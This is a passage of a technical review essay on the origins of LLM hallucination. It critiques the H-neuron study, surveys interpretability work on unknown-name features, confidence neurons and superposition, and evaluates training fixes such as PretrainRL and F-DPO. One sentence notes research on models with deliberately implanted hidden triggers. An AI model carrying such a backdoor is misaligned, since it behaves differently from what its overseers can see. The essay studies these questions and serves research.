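where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), for example, gives a cosine of 24/25 and a drift of 0.04. They calculated the drift of each neuron's input weights uⱼ and output weights vⱼ, put the two figures on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked all the neurons in a model from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). A random set of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5.

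The H-neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Gao and colleagues call this "parameter inertia" and conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves the circuits behind hallucination.

The Mistral-Small figure is striking, but 0.58 is only slightly better than random. A random set of 35 neurons, the number in Gemma-3-4B, would average at least 0.58 about one time in 20. Gao and colleagues do report a p-value below 0.001 for the Gemma and Llama models, using a test that compares the cosines directly instead of the ranks. Their discussion of the results omits Mistral-7B, and they claim the pattern only for "most models".

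The method of selecting H-neurons could also produce low drift by itself. Suppose post-training adds a change of length 1, at right angles to the existing weights, to each of two neurons. A neuron whose weights have length 10 would have a drift of 0.005, while one whose weights have length 2 would have a drift of 0.106, about 20 times as much. Neurons with long output weights also tend to have larger CETT scores, and an L1 penalty favours neurons whose scores vary widely. The search may therefore pick neurons whose weights change direction less under the same update, whatever those neurons respond to. Ranking the drift of neurons selected for an unrelated label would test this.

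Low drift also doesn't guarantee that a neuron behaves as it did before. The measure ignores changes in the length of the weights, so a neuron whose output weights doubled would have a drift of zero while contributing twice as much. It also omits the second set of input weights, gⱼ, which help determine when the neuron is active. And if post-training changes earlier layers, a neuron whose own weights stay the same can receive different inputs and become active in new situations.

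Finally, the ranking covers only one list of neurons per model. The repeated searches in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* returned lists that only partly overlapped, and most selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons outside the list. Those outside neurons may carry the same signal, and nobody has measured how much post-training changed them.

### From timing to cause

The argument from these tests to the next-token objective has four steps:

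1. Base models contain the signal.
2. The signal therefore existed before post-training.
3. Pretraining therefore produced it.
4. The next-token objective therefore produced it.

The evidence that base models contain the signal is good, at least for short factual questions. The base-model test did not include questions about invented things, on which the detector for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had failed.

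If the base model contains the signal, the signal existed before post-training, but the neurons' effect on behaviour may be newer. Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons only in instruction-tuned models, so they have no evidence that the same neurons make a base model more compliant. Pretraining might produce neurons that respond to unfamiliar names, and post-training might then connect them to guessing or abstaining. This is plausible because, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* notes, researchers using another method found mechanisms in base models that affect the behaviour of chat models.

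It is also reasonable to conclude that pretraining produced the signal, since a network's weights start out random and something must have organised them. But "pretraining" can cover several stages. Olmo 3's developers included question answering and instructions in its midtraining data, before the base model was complete. If other developers did the same, H-neurons could come from a late stage that already resembles post-training. Gao and colleagues compared only the finished base model with the finished assistant, so they can't rule this out.

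No experiment supports the inference that the next-token objective is the cause. All six models are transformers trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. Since the objective, the type of text and the basic design never varied separately, comparing the models can't show which of the three mattered.

A model's knowledge of French would pass the same two tests. Neurons that respond to French in the assistant would probably also respond to it in the base model, and instruction tuning might barely change them. The next-token objective helped produce that knowledge, but so did the French text. A model trained the same way on English alone would not have it.

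### What the cited theory supports

Gao and colleagues rely on theory for the missing step. They argue that the next-token objective rewards fluent text whether it is true or false, so models must often fabricate what they don't know. Krestnikov's experiments showed that their argument is too strong where the text repeats a fact or the errors about it are scattered. Gao and colleagues also cite the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues and present their own results as empirical evidence for its theory.

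Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to density estimation in general, whether or not the model is a transformer that predicts the next word. They add that a particular architecture can introduce further errors.

The *Nature* version, published four months after the H-neuron study, is worded more like Gao and colleagues' claim, but its main theorem still applies to any language model. In the abstract, Kalai and colleagues write that next-word pretraining "creates statistical pressure towards hallucination". In the methods section, they define next-word prediction as writing the probability of a sequence as a product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, which is possible for any distribution over texts. The new wording therefore doesn't add a result about training on one token at a time.

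The narrower reading has spread anyway. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* describes the 2025 paper as an argument that hallucination inevitably follows from next-token prediction "under finite data". That condition matters because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would produce no falsehoods. Even in theory, then, the objective causes errors only when combined with something else, such as limited data or a model that represents some facts poorly.

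The neuron results don't test the theorem either, because the theorem gives a minimum error rate and doesn't address how a network represents its errors. It would also hold for a base model in which no small set of neurons predicted hallucination.

### Errors that appear during training

Studies that follow models through training can show more precisely when errors begin. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers that became overconfident about people who weren't in their training data as they began to learn individual facts. The models were still less confident about these people than about people they had seen, so confidence could separate the two groups on average. If H-neurons reflect a similar difference, they should begin to predict errors when a model starts to learn individual facts, and not before.

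Zucchet and colleagues also investigated the long plateau before that point. They saved a model's attention patterns at different stages of training, then trained new models that had to use the saved patterns. A new model that used patterns from after the plateau had no plateau itself. They conclude that a model learns during the plateau to attend to the person's name, which then lets the feed-forward layers store facts about that person efficiently.

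The training text also affected the length of the plateau, which was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Too much imbalance, however, led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Zucchet and colleagues trained every model on the next-token loss, so their results don't show whether another objective would produce the same overconfidence.

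In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked errors in reasoning. They represented knowledge as a graph, with points for people or things and arrows for the relations between them, then trained small transformers to write out a path from one point to another.

In one task, the prompt listed the arrows the model could use. Early in training, models often used arrows that were in the full graph but not in the prompt, an error that Dai and colleagues call path reuse. Models trained on 20% of the available examples later learned to follow the prompt, but models trained on only 0.1% kept making the error however long training continued. Because path reuse is a failure to follow the prompt, it does little to explain why a model invents a birthday.

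The other task gave the model no arrows, so it had to rely on memory. Models first became almost perfect, then got worse with further training. On a graph of 1,000 points, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85 with 50 communities, but only from 1.00 to 0.98 with ten. The models had begun to skip intermediate points. If David is linked to John and John to Kim, a model might link David directly to Kim. Dai and colleagues call this path compression. In ordinary text, it would produce a plausible false statement about two people.

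They suggest it happens because points a few steps apart often occur in the same training sequence. Suppose David has 20 direct links, each followed 5% of the time, and 60% of paths from David reach Kim in two steps. If a model gives direct links 90% of the weight and two-step paths 10%, each direct link gets 4.5% and Kim gets 6%. Greedy decoding would then choose Kim, although David has no direct link to Kim.

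This could explain some errors about facts that the training text repeats, which the singleton theorem doesn't cover. But the effect may be weaker in ordinary pretraining. Dai and colleagues trained on the same paths many times, making seven passes through the data between measurements, whereas developers usually remove duplicate documents. Dai's team did find a similar pattern when it turned paths through a graph of 500 people into short stories. Models skipped the fewest people early in training, and never skipped so few again after the loss had levelled off.

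As in the H-neuron study, the explanation goes further than the experiments. Dai and colleagues varied the graph, the number of layers and the transformer design, but not the training objective, and path compression appeared throughout. They attribute it to the training data when discussing these results, but their conclusion refers to "fundamental limitations of next-token prediction". The strong effect of the graph's structure supports a role for the data.

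Their work also shows that errors from pretraining need not be permanent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to about 0.3. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by up to about 0.2, but sometimes made heavily affected models worse. A fault can arise in pretraining and still be easier to correct afterwards, although Gao and colleagues argue that the origin of the H-neurons determines whether developers should work on pretraining or post-training.

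### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could date the neurons using Olmo 3, whose developers have published intermediate versions from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. They could apply one fixed classifier to all of these versions to see when the assistant's H-neurons became predictive, and repeat the neuron search at each stage to see whether other neurons had carried the signal earlier. They could also compare the H-neurons with random neurons and with neurons selected for an unrelated label, which the original study did not do.

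To identify the cause, researchers would have to train models from scratch and change one part of training at a time. The training text could include invented biographies, so the researchers would know exactly which facts each model had seen and how often. The table lists changes that would test the main explanations.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
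| Producing one token at a time | Train a diffusion model on the same text | The diffusion model gives fewer false answers |
| Fitting the distribution of the text | Reward "I don't know" for unseen facts during pretraining | False answers fall, and the diffusion model does no better than the ordinary one |
| Rare facts in the text | State each fact many times | False answers fall although the loss is the same |
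| Post-training | Give every base model the same post-training | False answers become more common afterwards |

Researchers should also combine these changes, because two causes may work only together. Suppose models trained on the ordinary loss give false answers to 60% of questions when facts are rare and 10% when they are common, while models rewarded for abstaining give false answers to 5% in both cases. Rarity then raises the error rate only under the ordinary loss, so the errors depend on the combination of the objective and the rarity of the facts.

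The same models would help settle what the H-neurons do. Researchers could find the neurons in a model that guesses, then continue training a copy of it with a reward for abstaining. If the neurons still responded to questions about unfamiliar people after the copy had learned to say "I don't know", they would be markers of missing knowledge, and finding them in a base model would not mean that the model had to guess. If their activity fell as the guessing stopped, and restoring it brought the guesses back, that would greatly strengthen the case that pretraining had built part of the mechanism that produces hallucinations.

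## Other internal signals of knowing and not knowing

A model asked about a person it has no facts about must either guess or decline to answer. Several groups have traced parts of the process that leads to one or the other, mostly by studying features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that ideally corresponds to one concept, and it can involve all of the hidden state's numbers at once.

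Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state x from a long list of directions, as x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b, where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant vector. A penalty keeps all but a few activations at zero, so each feature tends to have one recognisable meaning, such as a particular city.

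### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model has facts about a name. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

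Ferrando and colleagues then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of a name. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 as an unknown-name feature. They scored each feature separately on four kinds of name and chose the one whose lowest score was highest, so a feature that worked only for films would not be chosen. In the smaller model, the chosen unknown-name feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

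The autoencoders had learned from the base model's activity on pretraining text, so these features don't come from post-training, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction to its hidden state, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in that direction, the model declined far less often. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

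The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so adding them shows little about how the model normally works. Removing the direction is better evidence because it changed the model's behaviour without adding a large vector. This result suggests that pretraining taught the model to recognise names and that post-training connected this recognition to declining. Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 included refusals intended to reduce hallucination, which would have encouraged that connection.

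The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Certain attention heads in these models copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name direction made those heads attend less to the name, even when it was well known. Asking the model what it knew was less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names.

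Researchers could compare H-neurons directly with the unknown-name direction in Llama-3.1-8B, because Gao and colleagues studied that model too. The cosine similarity between an H-neuron's output weights and the unknown-name direction in the same layer measures how strongly the neuron writes that signal. A high value would mean that the neuron helps mark names as unfamiliar, so silencing it could lead to more guessing.

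### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline to answer by default, and to answer only when something switches that default off. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Their tool is related to the sparse autoencoder but also estimates how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activation of others.

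When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

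A simple numerical example shows how such a mechanism could fail. Suppose every conversation starts with one unit of pressure to decline, recognising a name subtracts up to two units, and the model declines whenever the total is above zero. Batkin's name subtracts nothing, so the model declines. Jordan's subtracts 2, which leaves −1, so it answers. A fairly familiar name that subtracts 1.2 leaves −0.2, so the model answers whether or not it has the fact in question, because the total depends only on how well it recognises the name.

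Something like this seems to have happened when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

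A stronger default would prevent some of these errors but also some correct answers. If the model in the numerical example declined whenever the total was above −0.5, it would stop inventing papers by Karpathy, but it would also decline questions about him that it could answer.

Some of the interventions fit this account well. Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. They also examined only a handful of prompts, so their work does not show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

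The default seems to be a product of post-training, because it depends on the conversation format. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as operating as a base model here, but it still had the finished assistant's weights. The example therefore shows that post-training left the tendency to guess intact outside conversations, but it provides little evidence about which features the real base model had. The evidence that name recognition predates post-training comes from Ferrando and colleagues' work on other models.

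Gao and colleagues excluded questions that a model declined to answer, so if their models work like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hallucinations they studied should mostly resemble the Karpathy case. Some H-neurons might then be part of a recognition signal that was active when it should not have been. Silencing them would make the model decline more often, as over-compliance also predicts, but the hallucinations would have come from mistaken familiarity rather than a tendency to please the user.

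### Errors about facts the model has

Recognition can't explain an error about two famous people when the model has the relevant facts about both. In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested for such errors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. In their illustrative example, the model must decide whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. They also asked about the decisive facts separately, in two further questions without web search.

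The table shows results for the four models in their higher reasoning settings. The last column gives the share of all errors that occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Errors | Errors when both facts were right | Errors otherwise | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
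| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |

The last column is easy to misread because Gemini answered both separate questions correctly for 98% of the pairs. Most of its few errors therefore came from that group, even though having the facts made an error about ten times less likely. The errors nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, which is better evidence that the models failed to use what they knew. Six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting then made no errors. More reasoning also helped some models, and cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%.

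Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to pretraining. In their mathematical model, a common association, such as relativity with Einstein, outweighs a rarer one that the prompt requires. But they derive this partly by assuming that once a prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative plausibility, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names can't be the cause. They suggest that the associations are more specific, for instance between a person and an award, but they couldn't count them without access to the training text. They describe their evidence as behavioural rather than mechanistic.

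These errors are also hard to detect from the model's internal signals. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B's answers with three detectors based on internal activity, the AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.66. Methods based on the model's uncertainty reached at most 0.58. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would probably miss these errors too.

### Features that predict errors

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors when a model answers instead of declining. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature, measured before the answer began, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something was undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Pretraining may therefore have produced a concept of missing information that the chat model uses for gaps in its own knowledge.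 But the search covered only chat models, so it can't show whether the feature began to predict errors in pretraining or later.

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave 1.3 million images of random noise to a pretrained image model and trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states. Many of the resulting features corresponded to coherent categories when the researchers tested them on real photographs, which suggests that meaningless input can activate meaningful features in the model. In some cases, adding a feature to the model's hidden state made it classify unrelated photographs as that feature's category.

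Scrambling had a similar effect on text. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled the individual words of passages, the number of active features in Pythia-160M, a small base model, rose by as many as 81 on average in one layer. Shuffling longer runs of words had a smaller effect. They interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on uncertain input. But the count could also rise because the autoencoders were trained on ordinary text and may need more features to reconstruct an unusual hidden state.

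To test whether features were linked to hallucination, the researchers had the chat version of Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles and used a separate model to score each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). Features that were active while the model read an article predicted whether its summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy. They then took the quarter of summaries with the worst scores and suppressed the ten most predictive of 16,384 features. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

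Part of that fall may come from selecting the worst summaries. Any change to the output is likely to improve an extremely bad summary, so suppressing ten random features might also lower the average. The scores also measure faithfulness to an article, not truth about the world. The experiment used only a chat model, so it does not show whether these ten features predicted unfaithful summaries before post-training.

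Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, chose features by their effect on the answer. For feature i, they calculated

Cᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ · (w_wrong − w_correct)

where w_wrong and w_correct are the weights the model uses to score the wrong and the correct token. A positive value means that the feature favours the wrong token. They kept the 100 features with the largest average effect, out of 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B, and trained a detector on them that outperformed earlier methods on two question sets.

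This method may select features that help to produce particular wrong answers but are unrelated to any internal signal that the model is missing a fact. For example, if a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, a feature that represents Sydney will make the wrong token more likely, but the same feature is useful when Sydney is the right answer. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

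More generally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that classifiers, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers could usefully check H-neurons against such a network by repeating the neuron search on a copy of the model with random weights, using the original questions and answers. Any success in predicting errors would have to come from the wording, since the copy would have no knowledge.

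### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons change how confident a prediction is without favouring any particular answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied two kinds in models of up to 7 billion parameters. One kind, "entropy neurons", has unusually large output weights but writes mostly in directions that have no direct effect on the token scores. These neurons change confidence through normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the model scores the possible tokens. When an entropy neuron adds more to the hidden state, normalisation shrinks everything else more.

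Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the hidden state, normalisation halves the difference to 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Greedy decoding would still choose the first token. For the unknown birthday, the neuron could spread the probability more evenly over the dates, but it would not make the model say "I don't know".

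"Token frequency neurons" move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. One would expect a model with little information about what comes next to predict something close to those frequencies. Both kinds of neuron occur in GPT-2, which had no post-training, so pretraining alone can produce them.

Entropy neurons could turn up in a search for H-neurons. Their large output weights could give them high CETT scores and the low drift that Gao and colleagues found. If their activity rises when the model is uncertain, it would also help to predict errors. Comparing the entropy neurons and H-neurons found in one model would be a simple check.

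### Whether single neurons are meaningful units

Researchers turned from neurons to features largely because of superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These patterns point in three evenly spaced directions, so later layers can tell them apart as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the second neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022, studied this mixing in networks small enough to understand fully.

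If the theory is right, an H-neuron carries only part of a signal spread across many neurons. A classifier could still use it, but picking that neuron over others would be partly arbitrary, as the correlated neurons in the replication suggest. Silencing it would remove little of the signal and would disturb other concepts. But Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had already used single-neuron classifiers to find individual neurons closely tied to particular features of the input, so the older view did not require every neuron to be uninterpretable.

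In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function for each sign of their activation, positive or negative.

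In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the next-token loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of what neurons do, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

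*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

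*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong reply by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), extended Goodfire's test to 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear role, there may be too many to follow.

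If neurons are as readable as Cammarata and the others argue, the H-neurons should be easy to check. Gemma-3-4B has only about 35, and researchers could describe each one from the text that activates it most and the words it makes more likely. Some might respond to unfamiliar names, others to answers in general. Gao and colleagues selected the neurons by the size of their contributions, which doesn't show what they respond to. The CETT score also ignores the sign of an activation. If positive and negative activations usually have different functions, the score combines two functions in one number, and a search that separated them might choose different neurons.

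A neuron could be readable and still have little effect on its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. The weak effects of scaling a few H-neurons on factual accuracy are therefore consistent with both superposition and readable neurons. For a larger intervention, superposition favours shifting the hidden state along a direction, while readable neurons would let researchers choose a larger group of neurons by their described functions.

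In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. This gives some support to the idea that post-training reuses what pretraining built. However, they studied models with deliberately implanted faults, such as hidden triggers, rather than ordinary assistants, so the H-neurons may not follow the same pattern.

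## How far changes in training reduce hallucination

If pretraining makes models invent facts, changing it should reduce hallucination, and if later training is responsible, changing only that should be enough. But a change in training can lower a model's error count either by teaching it missing facts or by making it decline to answer more often, and only the second effect provides much evidence about the model's tendency to guess.

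### Training against popular wrong answers

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trace many factual errors to an imbalance in the training text. In their example, the statement that Brand A's shoes are red appears 1,000 times as often as the statement that Brand B's are blue. A model may then learn to associate "shoes are" with "red" regardless of the brand.

The next-token loss penalises this shortcut only slightly. A model that ignores the brand and gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average loss about 0.008 nats higher than one that uses the brand. If the two sentences were equally common, ignoring the brand would add 0.69 nats to the loss, almost 90 times as much. The loss is still lowest when the model gets both brands right, so the objective doesn't require the error, but the imbalance weakens the training signal that would correct it.

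PretrainRL tries to correct such errors in four steps:

1. Put factual questions to a base model and collect the answers it considers most probable.
2. For each type of question, such as "What is the capital of …?", list the 20 answers the model favours most.
3. Pair the correct answer to each question with five wrong answers drawn at random from that list.
4. Train the model on these pairs with a loss that has two terms.

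The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning:

L = −ln σ(β × m), where m = ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))

Here w is the correct answer and l is the wrong one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much the gap counts.

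This term depends only on how likely the correct answer is relative to the wrong one. If the correct answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% and the wrong one's falls from 40% to 4%, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the correct answer is now half as likely. The second term, the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer, is meant to prevent this.

The table shows the accuracy of base models on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, and on a second set of questions built from the Wikidata database.

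| Model and questions | Before | DPO term only | Next-token term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.7% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 24.0% | 38.5% | 31.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikidata | 27.6% | 54.4% | 53.2% | 64.7% |

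Comparing the last two columns is a reasonable test of the training objective, because the starting model, the questions and the amount of training data were the same. The model itself generated the wrong answers, so the DPO term added no outside facts. Using both terms was better in every row, by 8 to 37 points.

But the data mattered too. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, the next-token term alone accounted for 17 of the 25 points gained. Training on more text that stated the facts removed many errors, even though it used the same kind of loss that supposedly causes them.

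Liu and colleagues' own figures count against their view that the models mostly knew these facts already but gave them too little probability. Before training, the correct answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers for 31.6% of PopQA questions. After training, the model answered 37.7% correctly, so for at least 6% of the questions it gave a correct answer that had not been among those 50. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 63.4%, and the equivalent minimum is 22%.

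One of Liu and colleagues' examples has the same problem. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the correct answer, "Yungay Province", 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a sign of latent memory, but a model could produce that answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question.

The paper describes no separate set of test questions, so the models seem to have been tested on facts they had just studied. This is a fair test of whether they can learn those facts, but it doesn't show what they do with facts they haven't studied. Liu and colleagues also didn't count abstentions. Qwen3-4B still failed to answer 62% of the PopQA questions correctly, and most of those failures were probably false statements, since the prompt asked for a short answer and included only examples of answered questions.

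Despite the method's name, Liu and colleagues applied it to base models that had already finished pretraining. They argue for applying it before post-training because knowledge becomes more rigid afterwards. But on PopQA, accuracy rose only slightly more in the base version of Qwen3-4B (24.6 points) than in the instruction-tuned version (22.5 points). The base model kept most of its other abilities, apart from a drop of nearly six points on BBH, a reasoning test, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut its score on school mathematics from 84% to below 1%.

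### Pretraining losses that leave room for ignorance

A cleaner test of the objective would keep the text the same and stop the loss from penalising "I don't know". One way is to add a special token for it and give that token partial credit whatever the text says next. With a credit of one quarter, the loss on a fact would be

−ln(P(correct answer) + 0.25 × P("I don't know"))

For the unknown birthday, putting all the probability on "I don't know" gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, compared with 5.90 for spreading it over 365 dates. The model would learn to abstain even if every obituary in the training text gave a date. If it had good evidence for one answer, and the other possibilities were scattered, it would give that answer more probability than "I don't know" once the answer's chance of being right passed 62.5%. If false answers fell under this loss, that would be evidence that the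 objective contributes to hallucination, since the facts in the text would be the same.

Another option is to exclude from the loss any facts that the model can look up. In the obituary, the model would learn to write a database query after "was born on", and the date the query returned would not count toward the loss. Training would then never reward the model for spreading probability over dates. Researchers could test this by disconnecting the database. If the model still invented birthdays, the cause would have to be something other than the loss on those dates, such as training on passages whose facts had been left in the loss.

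Developers could also have a model write whole continuations during pretraining and reward those that a judge rates as factual. This changes the objective, but it also gives the model information from the judge. If the judge uses an encyclopaedia, the error rate might fall only because the model has learned more facts. To separate this effect from that of the new objective, researchers could give a second model the judge's corrections as ordinary training text.

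### Preference tuning with factuality labels

The preferred answer in a preference-tuning pair can be false. A rater might choose a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra", and training would then reward the error.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct for this with a method called F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated, and added answers that a model had altered to include plausible false claims. When the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other was factual, they swapped them so that the factual answer was preferred. The resulting dataset had 45,000 pairs.

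They also changed the loss to −ln σ(β(m − λ)) for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, with λ set to 100. All other pairs use the ordinary DPO loss. Subtracting λ keeps the gradient with respect to m large. If β is 0.1 and m is 20, the gradient is only 12% of its maximum under ordinary DPO, but more than 99% under the modified loss.

Seven instruction-tuned models then answered new questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows the hallucination rate, which Chaduvula and colleagues define as the share of answers rated below 5.

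| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which supports the claim that post-training can itself add hallucinations. F-DPO reduced hallucination in six models but increased it in Gemma-2-2B, although the abstract says that it fell in every model. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test questions. If so, Gemma's increase is nine answers and could be chance, as could ordinary DPO's smallest increase, which is four answers. The improvement in Qwen3-8B would be 170 answers, far too many to be chance.

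The size of that improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and rated the answers. Some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini labels as factual. The main results also omit accuracy and abstention rates, so the models may have made fewer false claims partly by making fewer claims. Qwen3-8B, the most improved model, did become slightly less helpful.

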